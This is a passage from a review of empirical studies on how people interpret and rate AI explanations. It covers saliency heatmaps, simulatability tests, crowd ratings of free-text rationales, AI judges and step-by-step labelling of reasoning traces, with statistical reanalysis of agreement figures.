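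In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), the same five researchers asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers to rate words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. Of the workers, 64 saw random colours and 36 saw colours based on SHAP, a method that averages a word's effect on the prediction over many combinations of the other words. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in four of the five analyses. A dash means the researchers reported no test.

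| Factor | English reviews, random | German sentences, random | English reviews, integrated gradients | Wikipedia, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Place in the session | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Capital letters | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sentiment of the word | Yes | – | No | – |

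Word length, place in the session and capital letters also affected ratings of the SHAP heatmaps. Of these biases, only word length appeared in all five analyses. The evidence for an effect of sentiment is weaker, because the effect appeared in only one of two tests. The second test had fewer than half as many ratings of ordinary heatmaps, though, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

The Wikipedia study also found that a word's colour influenced how important readers in both groups judged a neighbouring word to be, though the direction of the effect is unsettled. In the random heatmaps, a moderately red word such as "York" seemed more important when the word before it, "New", was redder. A redder neighbour that was not part of the same phrase made the word seem less important. In the SHAP heatmaps, the influence within a phrase came from the word on the right instead, and it raised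 some ratings and lowered others. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this is because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on each other.

### Attempts to correct the display

If readers' errors are predictable, a designer could try to cancel them out. Schuff and colleagues used their statistical model to find words that readers would probably overrate or underrate, then made the overrated words paler and the underrated words redder. They also tried bar charts, where each word's bar has its own area, which is the same size however long the word is. The 60 people in the integrated-gradients study saw 50 sentences in each format.

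The bars removed the effect of word length, and the adjusted colours removed the drift over the session. But the adjusted colours replaced the old word-length bias with a different, equally large one, and most of the other biases remained after both corrections. Readers still made relative judgments with bars, even though bars have a fixed top and bottom that they could use as reference points.

Showing word importance with bars reduces word-length bias, but in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), readers of medical documents consistently found bars less useful than other formats. A developer who chose the most popular format might therefore bring the bias back.

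### Predicting what a model will do

Researchers can check a person's prediction of a model's output against the actual output, but they have no correct answers for checking ratings of importance. They call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs, and they test an explanation by measuring how much it improves those predictions.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of this test with 32 undergraduates who had all taken a course in computer science or statistics. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples of a model's outputs and predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and made the same predictions again. In the counterfactual test, they saw an input, the model's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the output for the edited version, first without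 and then with an explanation of the original output.

In these designs, students never saw an explanation of the output they had to predict, because some explanations, including LIME's, contain or nearly reveal the model's output. The researchers also chose inputs on which the model was wrong half the time, so a student who simply gave the correct answer to each question would have scored 50%.

The models classified film reviews by sentiment or used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation:

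- LIME gave weights to a few words or details.
- Anchor gave a rule, such as a word whose presence made the same output very likely.
- Prototype used a different classifier, which compares each input with known cases, and showed the closest case.
- Decision boundary showed a series of edits that would change the output.
- Composite combined the other four.

Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on personal details. The next table shows the change in their accuracy after seeing explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both kinds of data.

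| Method | Reviews | Personal details | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant, and neither was for highlighted words in reviews. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, we would expect one such result by chance even if no explanation helped. Students also answered the same questions a second time, so practice may account for part of any gain. But the margins of error were 8 to 13 points either way, so the experiment could have been too small to detect useful effects.

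An accurate explanation can still be unhelpful. In one example, the model rated "a bittersweet film" positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the reason. In an edited version of the review, "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and some other words changed, and the model switched to negative. Anchor's rule applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't cover the edited one. After seeing explanations of various kinds, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right for this item.

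### Letting people experiment with the model

The students may have had too little contact with the model. Some told Hase and Bansal that they struggled to remember what they had learned from the 16 examples. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), Arora, Pruthi and colleagues therefore let 173 Mechanical Turk workers edit the inputs and watch the output change. The models classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. People get this right only about 60% of the time, compared with almost 90% for the models, so the workers were unlikely to have strong beliefs of their own to project onto the models.

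In each training round, workers guessed the model's output for a review, then saw the actual output and, in most groups, highlights. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence, and the output and highlights updated as they typed. After every two training reviews, they got a test review without highlights. Sessions lasted 90 minutes and paid $20 plus bonuses for correct guesses and successful edits. On average, each worker saw the model's output for about 225 different texts.

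Workers predicted the models' output little better than chance. One model was linear, meaning it scores a review by adding up a contribution from each word. Highlights based on its weights are as faithful to the model as highlights can be, but workers who saw them guessed right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who did not. For BERT, a neural network, workers guessed right 57.1% of the time without explanations and between 55.7% and 60.5% with them. None of these differences was statistically significant.

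The result for the linear model is especially informative because an unfaithful explanation can't account for it. Workers guessed the model's output for each review before seeing that review's highlights, so they had to remember the weights of many words from earlier reviews and add them up. Knowing that "family" points towards "fake" isn't enough to predict the output for a review with a hundred other words.

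One group of workers learned which words pushed BERT toward each label, but not how the words' effects combined. They saw highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT, along with lists of the 20 words the linear model most associated with each label. On test reviews, they lowered BERT's confidence by an average of 23.6 points, against 9.2 for workers without explanations, and changed its output on 31.6% of the reviews, against 12.4%. However, they were no better at predicting its output.

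Highlights from LIME and integrated gradients gave no such advantage on test reviews, even though workers used them. With LIME, 67% of the words that workers replaced first were among the most strongly highlighted fifth, but editing those words lowered BERT's confidence less than editing words highlighted by integrated gradients or the imitating model.

### Ratings and measured usefulness

Developers often find it easier to ask whether people like an explanation than to test what they can do with it. Hase and Bansal asked their students to rate each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed "why the system thought what it did". LIME and Composite got the highest ratings overall, although Composite produced no clear improvement in any column of the table. In the counterfactual test, students who rated an explanation higher were not reliably more likely to predict the next output correctly.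 For reviews, an increase in the rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. There may be a modest link, but the ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped.

In a later experiment, reported in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), 36 computer science students predicted the verdicts of programs that detect AI-written text. The explanation method LIME got the best ratings on all three questions about usefulness, but students' accuracy fell from 74.1% to 64.4% after they saw its explanations. Two other methods, SHAP and Anchor, made no significant difference.

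LIME also did badly in a test without people. The researchers mixed human-written and AI-written sentences in the same text and checked whether the top-ranked word came from a sentence of the kind the detector reported. It did 54.6% of the time for LIME and 56.5% for random rankings. The students may have liked LIME partly because it showed them only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. Schoenegger and colleagues think this difference may also have affected the students' predictions.

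Explanations designed around readers' expectations get better ratings. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, interviewed ten people about how they spot fake reviews, then had a language model write explanations based on those methods. The 166 Prolific participants in the main study found these explanations easier to understand and more persuasive than highlights, and said they trusted them more. This may be only because sentences are more pleasant to read than coloured words. The study also measured participants' opinions of the explanations and did not test whether they could predict the classifier's output.

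All this fits Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that readers' ratings measure plausibility, so a high rating for a highlight is evidence about the reader's expectations rather than about the model.

Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026), in *Perceived System Predictability*, asked 200 Mechanical Turk workers how well they could predict a simple sentiment classifier, then compared their answers with how accurately they predicted it. The classifier added up a fixed score for each word, so the highlights accurately showed each word's effect. Workers who saw heatmaps felt better able to predict the classifier than those who saw bar charts of the same values, but the format had no significant effect on their accuracy. When the researchers added random noise to the classifier, workers' accuracy fell, but their confidence in predicting it did not.

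When the analysis controlled for trust and other factors, workers who felt better able to predict the classifier were somewhat more accurate, while those who trusted it more were less accurate. This differs from Hase and Bansal's result, perhaps because the questions were directly about prediction. But the simple correlation between workers' perceived ability and their accuracy was only 0.05, far too weak for a developer to rely on when identifying which users understand a system.

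The gap also appears when models explain their answers in words. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. When the volunteers saw GPT-4's explanations of its original answers, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The accuracy gain, which Hong and Roth count as an improvement, amounts to 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

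They also gave the task to two language models. The stronger model's accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points and the weaker model's by about 30. On the questions that people also answered, the language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so an explanation that helps a language model predict another model may do very little for a human reader. Researchers are tempted to use simulated readers because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, studies with people are hard to scale.

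## Crowd ratings of short written rationales

Hong and Roth's volunteers could barely use GPT-4's written explanations to predict its other answers. Most crowd studies of written rationales give workers an easier task. Workers see a question, an answer and a short rationale, and say whether the rationale justifies the answer. They judge the rationale as a whole rather than step by step, and don't judge whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

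### The usual question

In *WT5?!*, Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) trained a language model to write a rationale after each answer. One question was what a traveller could use to store a book, and the choices included a pocket, a suitcase, a synagogue and a backpack. The model chose "backpack" and gave the rationale "books are often found in backpacks". Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each rationale, and the researchers counted it as good if at least three said it supported the answer.

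A careful worker could rate this rationale either way. The sentence is true and supports the right choice, but people also keep books in suitcases, and the question does not specify how good a reason has to be.

The researchers collected ratings for 100 items from each of several datasets. They put a question with a known answer in every batch of ten and had the batch rated again if a worker got that question wrong. Two of the datasets came with rationales that other crowdworkers had written. In e-SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or leaves open another. Workers accepted 78% of its crowd-written rationales and 90% of the model's. In CoS-E, which covers everyday multiple-choice questions, they accepted only 16% of the crowd-written rationales and 30% of the model's. Many CoS-E rationales are nonsense. One gives "health complications" as the reason people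 fill a printer with ink. So the workers did not approve everything they saw, though nonsense is the easiest kind of bad rationale to spot.

### GPT-3 against crowd-written rationales

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, ran a much fuller study with GPT-3, then a leading language model. They gave GPT-3 a question, the correct answer and 8 to 24 examples of other questions with rationales, and had it write a rationale. Three workers then compared this rationale with a crowd-written one and chose the better of the two. The crowd-written rationales came from CoS-E, e-SNLI and ECQA, a later, more careful collection that covers the same everyday questions as CoS-E.

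The workers had approval ratings above 98% on more than 5,000 earlier tasks, earned about $15 an hour and had to pass an exam. The pass mark was 11 out of 18, the median score of the first 17 people to take the exam.

The table shows the share of votes for GPT-3's rationale, with Krippendorff's alpha in brackets. The remaining votes went to the crowd-written rationale or to a tie. In the last column, a filter described below chose the best of five rationales.

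| Compared with | GPT-3 given crowd-written examples | GPT-3 given the researchers' examples | Researchers' examples and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% (0.5) | 78.9% (0.5) | 93.5% (0.25) |
| ECQA | 34.4% (0.2) | 45.7% (0.4) | 70.1% (0.05) |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% (0.3) | 40.7% (0.2) | 43.2% (0.14) |

Better examples made GPT-3's rationales far more popular, and the filter helped further on the everyday questions. Against ECQA, GPT-3 won 70.1% of the votes, but alpha was only 0.05. Workers agreed on individual items little more than they would have if each had ignored the item and picked GPT-3 with a 70% chance. The overall preference is real, since workers choosing either side with equal chance would not favour one so heavily. But the votes are nearly useless for finding the particular items where GPT-3 did worse.

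#### What the workers rated

To understand these preferences, the researchers asked workers to rate other rationales one at a time. Workers first saw the rationale alone and said whether it was true and grammatical, or whether they needed more information to tell. They then saw the question and answer, and said whether the rationale added new information, whether that information helped to justify the answer, and whether there was enough of it. In a separate round, workers said whether the rationale was acceptable overall.

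GPT-3's rationales for everyday questions were almost perfectly grammatical, but workers found new information in only about 55% of them, compared with 80% for ECQA. This seems to have had little effect on whether workers rated them acceptable. Across all the ratings, acceptability was a poor sign that a rationale contained new information, with a rank correlation of only 0.05. Its correlation was 0.22 with support for the answer and 0.31 with grammar, though the grammar figure may be largely due to CoS-E, whose rationales were rated poorly on both grammar and acceptability.

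The format of the task also affected the results. Workers split their votes almost evenly between GPT-3 and ECQA when they compared rationales directly, yet they rated about 75% of GPT-3's rationales acceptable and only 55% of ECQA's. ECQA's rationales were supposed to explain why the other choices were wrong, but Wiegreffe and colleagues hid those choices from the workers. A remark about synagogues seems irrelevant to someone who sees only the answer "backpack". The researchers acknowledge that this may have put ECQA at a disadvantage.

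### Skewed ratings and real disagreement

Alpha for acceptability ran from 0.04 for ECQA to 0.52 for GPT-3's rationales on the sentence pairs. Like a low kappa, a low alpha can come from real disagreement or from skewed ratings, and the average ratings make it possible to separate the two. If a share p of all ratings are "acceptable", then

share of worker pairs who disagree = (1 − α) × 2p(1 − p)

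For e-SNLI, p is about 0.85 and alpha is 0.15, so two workers disagreed on about 22% of the rationales (0.85 × 2 × 0.85 × 0.15) and agreed on the other 78%. The same calculation gives the last two columns below, which are approximate because the published averages are rounded.

| Rationales | Ratings of "acceptable" | Alpha | Two workers agree | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 55% | 0.04 | 52% | 51% |
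| e-SNLI | 85% | 0.15 | 78% | 75% |
| CoS-E | 5% | 0.25 | 93% | 91% |
| GPT-3, everyday questions | 75% | 0.28 | 73% | 63% |
| GPT-3, sentence pairs | 50% | 0.52 | 76% | 50% |

Pairs of workers agreed about as often on e-SNLI's rationales as on GPT-3's for the same kind of problem. Alpha was still only 0.15 for e-SNLI, compared with 0.52 for GPT-3, almost entirely because ratings of e-SNLI's rationales were skewed toward acceptance. If workers had accepted only half of e-SNLI's rationales and still agreed on 78% of them, alpha would have been about 0.57.

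Skew doesn't explain the low agreement on ECQA, because workers accepted about half of these rationales and rejected the rest. Two workers agreed barely more often than they would by chance. If one worker rejected a rationale, the chance that a second also did was about 47%, compared with 45% for rationales in general. The disagreement may be more about the clutter in the rationales than the reasoning, since most workers who were asked said that ECQA's information supported the answer.

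Even allowing for skew, the e-SNLI ratings are not good enough for removing bad rationales, which requires workers to agree on which ones are bad. When one worker rejected an e-SNLI rationale, a second agreed only about 28% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-3's rationales on the sentence pairs.

All these figures probably overstate the workers' reliability. Wiegreffe and colleagues discarded and replaced a worker's ratings if removing them raised alpha substantially. This is a reasonable way to exclude careless workers, but it also excludes careful workers with unusual standards.

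### Training a filter on the ratings

A majority vote turns disagreement between workers into a single verdict. Wiegreffe and colleagues had GPT-3 write five rationales for each item, one with its most probable wording and four with some randomness, and three workers judged each rationale. In the test set of everyday questions, the majority accepted 725 of the 1,250 rationales, but for 328 of those, one of the three workers had voted to reject.

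The researchers also applied a stricter standard, which required all three workers to accept a rationale. GPT-3's most probable rationale met it for 46.3% of the everyday questions, and at least one of the five did for 79.5%. To pick out the acceptable rationales, the researchers trained a smaller language model on the workers' ratings to predict which ones people would accept.

| How one rationale of five was chosen | Everyday questions | Sentence pairs |
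|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6% | 14.7% |
| By GPT-3's own probabilities | 52.0% | 32.0% |
| By a filter that saw only the rationale | 47.3% | 30.9% |
| By the full filter | 59.9% | 38.7% |

The percentages show how often all three workers had accepted the chosen rationale. The filter in the third row was given neither the question nor the answer, so it could not check whether the rationale justified the answer. It still achieved more than half of the full filter's gain over random choice on the everyday questions, and about two-thirds on the sentence pairs. Some of this gain may be legitimate, since a false or garbled sentence is a bad reason for almost anything. But much of what the workers approved of could be detected from the rationale alone.

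When the full filter replaced GPT-3's most probable rationale, workers were much more likely to find that the replacement added new information and supported the answer, though its grammar was slightly worse. The pooled ratings therefore favoured substance, even though the link was too weak to see in individual ratings.

The workers' preferences were also similar to those of other workers. On the sentence pairs, a group who had done none of the earlier tasks unanimously accepted 35.0% of the filter's choices, about three-quarters of the best score possible with their ratings. The proportion was the same for the original group. Training on one randomly chosen rating per rationale worked nearly as well as training on the consensus of three (57.4% against 59.9% on the everyday questions, and 38.5% against 38.7% on the sentence pairs). As with reward models, scattered disagreements seem to have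 largely cancelled out.

### Empty rationales

Some rationales pass because they repeat the answer. Asked what happens to your body when you go to sleep, Narang and colleagues' model answered "relaxation" and gave the rationale that the body "goes into a state of relaxation". The researchers chose this as one of the model's better outputs on a task for which it had seen no example rationales. A worker asked to say yes or no to whether the rationale supports the answer can fairly say yes, even though it explains nothing to the reader.

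Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, taught crowd workers to notice whether a rationale added information. Their instructions included three worked examples: a rationale about something other than the answer, one that only joined the question and answer into a sentence, and one that added background knowledge. Three workers judged each item. They first said whether the rationale justified the answer. If they said yes, they rated how much it added beyond the question and answer, from nothing (0) to enough (3). Rationales that the majority rejected scored −1, and the others received the average of their added-information ratings.

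Under these instructions, workers are supposed to answer yes to the first question and give a 0 on the second when a rationale is empty, so even a careful worker's yes-or-no answer can't distinguish an empty rationale from a good one. Chen and colleagues left their purpose-built examples out of the human test because they had already taught workers to recognise them, so the study doesn't show how often trained workers catch empty rationales.

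Automatic scores have trouble with the same cases. Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, tested scores that measure how much a rationale helps a program predict the answer. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the useful rationale mentions that people can ride horses, and the empty one is "The answer is True." Across a set of such questions, a simple score averaged 0.121 for useful rationales and 0.673 for empty ones. Jiang and colleagues' own score, which ignores words that give the answer away, reversed the order, averaging 0.115 for useful rationales and 0.038 for empty ones. It also ranked the rationales of four language models in the same order as human judges. Chen and colleagues' automatic score, which they designed to penalise restatement, ranked the human judges' least favourite model first.

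### Good reasons for wrong answers

A rationale can also support a wrong answer. One model tested by Chen and colleagues produced the answer "hotel room" for where people normally take a bath, with the rationale "Bathing is normally done in hotel rooms." The rationale is false, but it supports the answer. Workers were told that the answer might be wrong and that they should ignore this, along with any mistakes of logic or grammar.

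Wiegreffe and colleagues likewise told workers to pretend that the given answer was correct. In pilot studies, the researchers themselves had struggled to judge a rationale fairly when they disagreed with its answer. The rule makes ratings easier to compare, but a worker's approval of a rationale is then no evidence that its answer is correct. The ratings also don't show whether the rationale would have changed the worker's own answer.

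Workers' approval of a rationale is not evidence that it reflects the model's reasoning. GPT-3 answered only 50.8% of the everyday questions correctly, but workers found its rationales for the correct answers acceptable about 75% of the time, whether or not GPT-3 would have chosen those answers. They did find that the rationales gave less support for the answer when GPT-3 would have chosen a different one. In those cases, the rationale cannot explain why GPT-3 chose its own answer. Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using such rationales in real systems until researchers understand this better.

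### Human and AI judges in 2026

AI judges now do much of this rating. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied models that say whether an image persuasively conveys a message such as "Make coffee at home" and give a rationale. To find an AI judge to rate these rationales, they first compared candidates with human judges. The human judges were three of the researchers, so the comparison is better evidence about people who know the material well than about crowdworkers.

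The three people agreed almost perfectly on whether the verdict followed from the rationale, with a kappa of 0.996. The language model GPT-5 agreed with their majority almost as well, at 0.992. Agreement was much higher than in the 2021 ratings, probably because the question was much easier. The models that wrote the rationales were told the verdict and asked to explain why the image was or wasn't persuasive, so a judge mostly had to notice which side the rationale took.

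The other question was whether the image supported the rationale's claims about it. Here GPT-5 agreed poorly with the human majority (kappa 0.145). Lee and colleagues rewrote the instructions, added five examples and switched to a newer model, GPT-6-astra. These changes raised kappa to 0.418. They then compared the revised judge with the human majority on 300 new rationales.

| | Humans accepted | Humans rejected |
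|---|---|---|
| AI judge accepted | 238 | 9 |
| AI judge rejected | 33 | 20 |

In 33 of the 42 disagreements, the AI judge rejected a rationale that the people had accepted. The people accepted 271 of the 300 rationales, so most disagreements were bound to be of this kind. The counts therefore don't establish Lee and colleagues' interpretation that the AI judge applies a more conservative standard. A judge with no leaning, who copied the human verdicts but reversed 14% of them at random to match the actual rate of disagreement, would reject about 38 rationales that people had accepted, more than the AI judge's 33. It would reject about 63 rationales in total, compared with 53 for the AI judge and 29 for the people.

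If anything, the error rates suggest that the AI judge was more lenient than people. It rejected 12% of the rationales that people accepted, but accepted 31% of those that people rejected. A judge that was simply stricter than people would have accepted hardly any of the rationales they rejected.

The people may still have been lenient. The AI judge was instructed to reject a rationale if any of its main claims was wrong, and to read text in the image exactly. In one of its examples, a sign had garbled words in the middle of the slogan "Turn your Clutter into Treasure!", but the rationale quoted the slogan as if it were intact, which is an error under those instructions. A person could easily read the intended slogan and miss the garbling. Some of the 33 rejections may be correct for reasons like this, and others may be the AI judge's mistakes. Someone outside both groups would have to check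 those images to find out.

Lee and colleagues also suggest using the AI judge as a screen, because people had accepted 96.4% of the rationales it accepted, about six percentage points more than the 90.3% they accepted overall. The screen would remove 20 of the 29 rationales that people rejected, but would also remove 33 that they accepted.

Lee and colleagues put the cost of the AI judge at $0.017 per rationale and that of three human judges at $0.60, about 35 times as much. They estimated the human cost by assuming pay of $12 an hour and a full minute per judgment. Wiegreffe and colleagues paid workers $0.20 to judge five short rationales. At that rate, three judgments of one rationale cost $0.12, about seven times the AI judge's cost. Checking a rationale against an image probably takes longer than reading a sentence, so the true ratio for Lee and colleagues' task may be between 7 and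 35.

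## Labelling each step of a chain of reasoning

The workers who rated rationales gave one verdict on a sentence or two. A reasoning trace may have many steps, and one verdict on the whole trace is not enough to locate a mistake. Several research groups have therefore paid people to judge traces step by step, partly to train reward models and partly to test automatic checkers. These judges agree well on where a mistake is when the final answer is wrong, but much less well on whether a trace with the right answer contains a mistake.

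### Finding the first mistake in school mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people check a language model's solutions to grade-school word problems. Raters saw the problem, a correct worked solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake, if there was one. A step counted as a major mistake if it contained an incorrect statement, or if the model would have to undo it to reach the right solution. The researchers then labelled every step before the mistake as correct and every step from there on as incorrect.

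Only 21 of 91 candidates qualified as raters, even though the problems needed only school arithmetic. To qualify, candidates had to identify the first major mistake in at least three of four solutions, all chosen because three of the researchers agreed on where that mistake was. This test was coarse, since someone who finds the first mistake only half the time would still pass 31% of the time. The researchers therefore gave a fifth of the training problems to two raters each, and discarded all the labels from four raters whose agreement was below 75%. They reviewed the disputed cases and found that those four had typically made errors.

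After this filtering, raters agreed on the first mistake 92% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.915. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but the correction makes little difference here because the solutions had about six steps each, so two raters would rarely pick the same step by luck. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that both figures are slightly too high, because they measured agreement on the same problems they had used to exclude raters.

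To compare finished models, raters then checked 200 solutions from each of ten models, all with the right final answer. Agreement on whether the whole trace was correct was 87%, only five points lower, but kappa was just 0.34. Rearranging the formula for kappa gives the agreement expected by chance:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.87 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) ≈ 0.80

Two raters who each accepted 89% of traces at random would agree about 80% of the time (0.89² + 0.11² ≈ 0.80). The actual raters, if they accepted traces at that rate, would both accept about 82 of every 100, disagree on 13 and both reject 4 or 5. When one of them rejected a trace, the other would also reject it only about 41% of the time.

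Uesato and colleagues argue that agreement is lower because errors in a solution with the right answer can be more subtle, while a solution with a wrong answer often has a fairly clear-cut mistaken step. Their examples support this. One trace gets the number of face masks right but includes the statement that "there are 2 days in a day". A rater rejected another because of a blank step before the answer, though the researchers thought the trace was correct. In a third, the rejected step multiplied 60 cookies by 10 cents to get $6, but its working contained stray decimals.

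The rarity of flawed traces also lowers kappa, however. If raters had rejected half the traces and still agreed on 87%, kappa would have been 0.74, so most of the drop from 0.915 to 0.34 comes from this imbalance. But explaining the drop doesn't make the rejections more dependable, and a developer who wants to remove flawed traces needs raters who reject the same ones.

The next table shows how much this affects the measured error rates of three of the models. Each figure is the share of right-answer traces that raters judged to contain a mistake.

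| How the researchers trained the model and chose its solutions | Average of the raters | Both raters | At least one rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on its own solutions with right answers, majority vote | 19.8% | 7.9% | 31.7% |
| Imitation of human solutions, majority vote | 11.4% | 4.8% | 18.0% |
| Imitation, then training and selection with a reward model | 3.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, so the labels are good enough to compare them. The labels are much less informative about how many traces are flawed. For the best model, the two raters never rejected the same trace. They agreed on about 93% of its traces, but with so few rejections, that is no better than chance.

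Disagreement this large also makes small differences hard to detect. The average error rate was 3.5% when the researchers picked solutions with a reward model trained on the human step labels, and 4.4% when they used one trained only on whether final answers were right. With the first model, the rate ranged from 0.5% if both raters had to mark an error to 6.5% if one was enough. With the second, it ranged from 0.6% to 8.3%. These ranges overlap, so the experiment can't establish that the human labels helped.

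### Showing labellers the final answer

Lightman and colleagues collected their step labels, a dataset called PRM800K, on harder problems from mathematics competitions. Before the main phase, each labeller answered 30 screening questions and had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. The researchers kept mixing in questions they had already labelled, removed labellers whose work became too poor, and wrote teaching material about common mistakes.

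The labelling instructions were stricter than the short definitions in the paper's main text. A step was neutral if it was correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contained only calculations that were easy to verify. It was positive if it also made progress towards the solution. All other steps were negative. A correct step could be labelled negative because its calculation was hard to check, so the labels partly measure how easy a step is to follow.

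Labellers saw the correct final answer but not a worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one route to the answer. Uesato and colleagues had run into this problem when they briefly asked raters to correct the mistaken step. Some corrections stayed too close to the worked solution, even when the model had been following a different, valid method.

The final answer, by contrast, can help labellers notice their own misunderstandings. Someone who thinks the second step is wrong, but sees that it leads to the right answer, has a reason to reread it. The answer also alerts labellers to mistakes in wrong solutions. In the main phase, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer, because the researchers had deliberately picked convincing wrong ones. A labeller could compare each solution's last line with the given answer and know, without reading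 the steps, that almost all the other solutions were flawed.

This is useful for producing training data, because the labeller can concentrate on finding the mistake. But the labels can't show how often people would have noticed that anything was wrong. A person who asks an AI model a question usually has no answer to compare with. Uesato and colleagues' raters had even more help, since they could compare the model's numbers with a worked solution line by line. Their 92% agreement is evidence about locating mistakes when a solution is available.

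Knowing the answer may also distort the labels. Labellers may read the steps too charitably when the solution's answer is right, or feel obliged to blame some step when it is wrong. The second risk is real in PRM800K because labellers occasionally received correct solutions that the automatic grading had marked as wrong. How often either distortion occurred is unknown because every labeller had seen the answer.

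### Separating evidence from logic

Answers to general questions are harder to label than arithmetic because they mix facts with inferences. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, a dataset that uses three language models' answers to such questions. Some questions, such as whether a black widow spider would have a use for peaches, needed everyday knowledge. Others, such as how much water a school uses in a week, needed estimates.

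The researchers trained a pool of 13 English-speaking annotators over three pilot rounds and collected five labels for each item. They asked about evidence and logic in separate tasks because they thought each would interfere with the other. In the evidence task, annotators compared a factual step with up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and labelled the step as fully supported, partially supported, contradicted or unsupported.

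In the logic task, annotators assumed all the facts were right and judged only whether a step followed from the question and the previous steps. One example gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows, so the step counts as logically correct.

Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for evidence and 0.46 for logic. In the final labels, 87.5% of the logical steps were marked correct. If individual annotators marked about the same share correct, an alpha of 0.46 would mean that two annotators agreed roughly 88% of the time, a rate similar to that of the raters who judged whole mathematics solutions.

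#### The answers left undecided

Jacovi and colleagues put 18% of the answers into a separate collection because they contained at least one step on which no three annotators chose the same label. This threshold leaves many narrowly decided steps in the main dataset, because a step counts as settled even if three annotators call the inference correct and two call it incorrect. Five people choosing between two options always produce a majority, so the undecided logical steps must be ones that some annotators did not judge for logic or that fewer than five people labelled.

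One disputed step in the evidence task reads "Westworld was directed by Jonathan Nolan". The Wikipedia paragraph says that Nolan directed the pilot episode of the television series *Westworld*, but there is also a film with that title. Annotators who read the paragraph correctly could still choose different labels, depending on what they think the step is about. They could choose full support if they think it is about the pilot, partial support if the whole series, and no support if the film.

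The researchers examined each disputed step and recorded one or more possible causes of the disagreement. The table lists the most common causes.

| Cause of disagreement | Evidence steps (199) | Logical steps (52) |
|---|---|---|
| Use of general knowledge | 26% | 15% |
| Boundary between two labels | 24% | – |
| Need for specialised knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% |
| Calculation or unit that was hard to check | – | 42% |
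| Mistake in an earlier step | 1% | 29% |
| Dispute over relevance | – | 23% |

Jacovi and colleagues think clearer instructions could settle some of these cases, particularly instructions on when to use general knowledge and how to choose between labels. For instance, the line between partial support and no support depends on whether the missing information is "important". Uncertainty on these two points accounts for at most half of the disputed evidence steps. Clearer instructions would do little for the most common problem with logical steps, because a calculation has a right answer even if the annotator can't work it out.

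Even a settled label can be misread, because the annotators judged whether a paragraph found by search supported each step, not whether the step was true. Of 40 steps labelled as unsupported, the researchers found that 21 were true. In some cases the search had returned the wrong paragraph, and in others the annotator needed to know something the paragraph left out, such as that "ACM" stands for the Association for Computing Machinery.

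### How much agreement depends on the question

The best evidence comes from studies that ask the same people several questions about the same reasoning traces. Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (*Beg to Differ*, 2025) studied models answering history and general-knowledge questions in six languages. They translated the traces into English where necessary and removed the final answers. Annotators read each question and trace, then chose the answer they thought the reasoning supported or marked the reasoning as inconclusive. They also judged whether the reasoning was logically coherent and contained enough information.

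Two annotators chose the same answer 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7. Agreement was 79% (kappa 0.53) for sufficient information and 69.7% (kappa 0.39) for coherence. The low kappa for coherence reflects real disagreement on about three traces in ten rather than skewed labels, because solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 50%. With only 72 annotations, each agreement rate has a margin of error of about ten percentage points or more.

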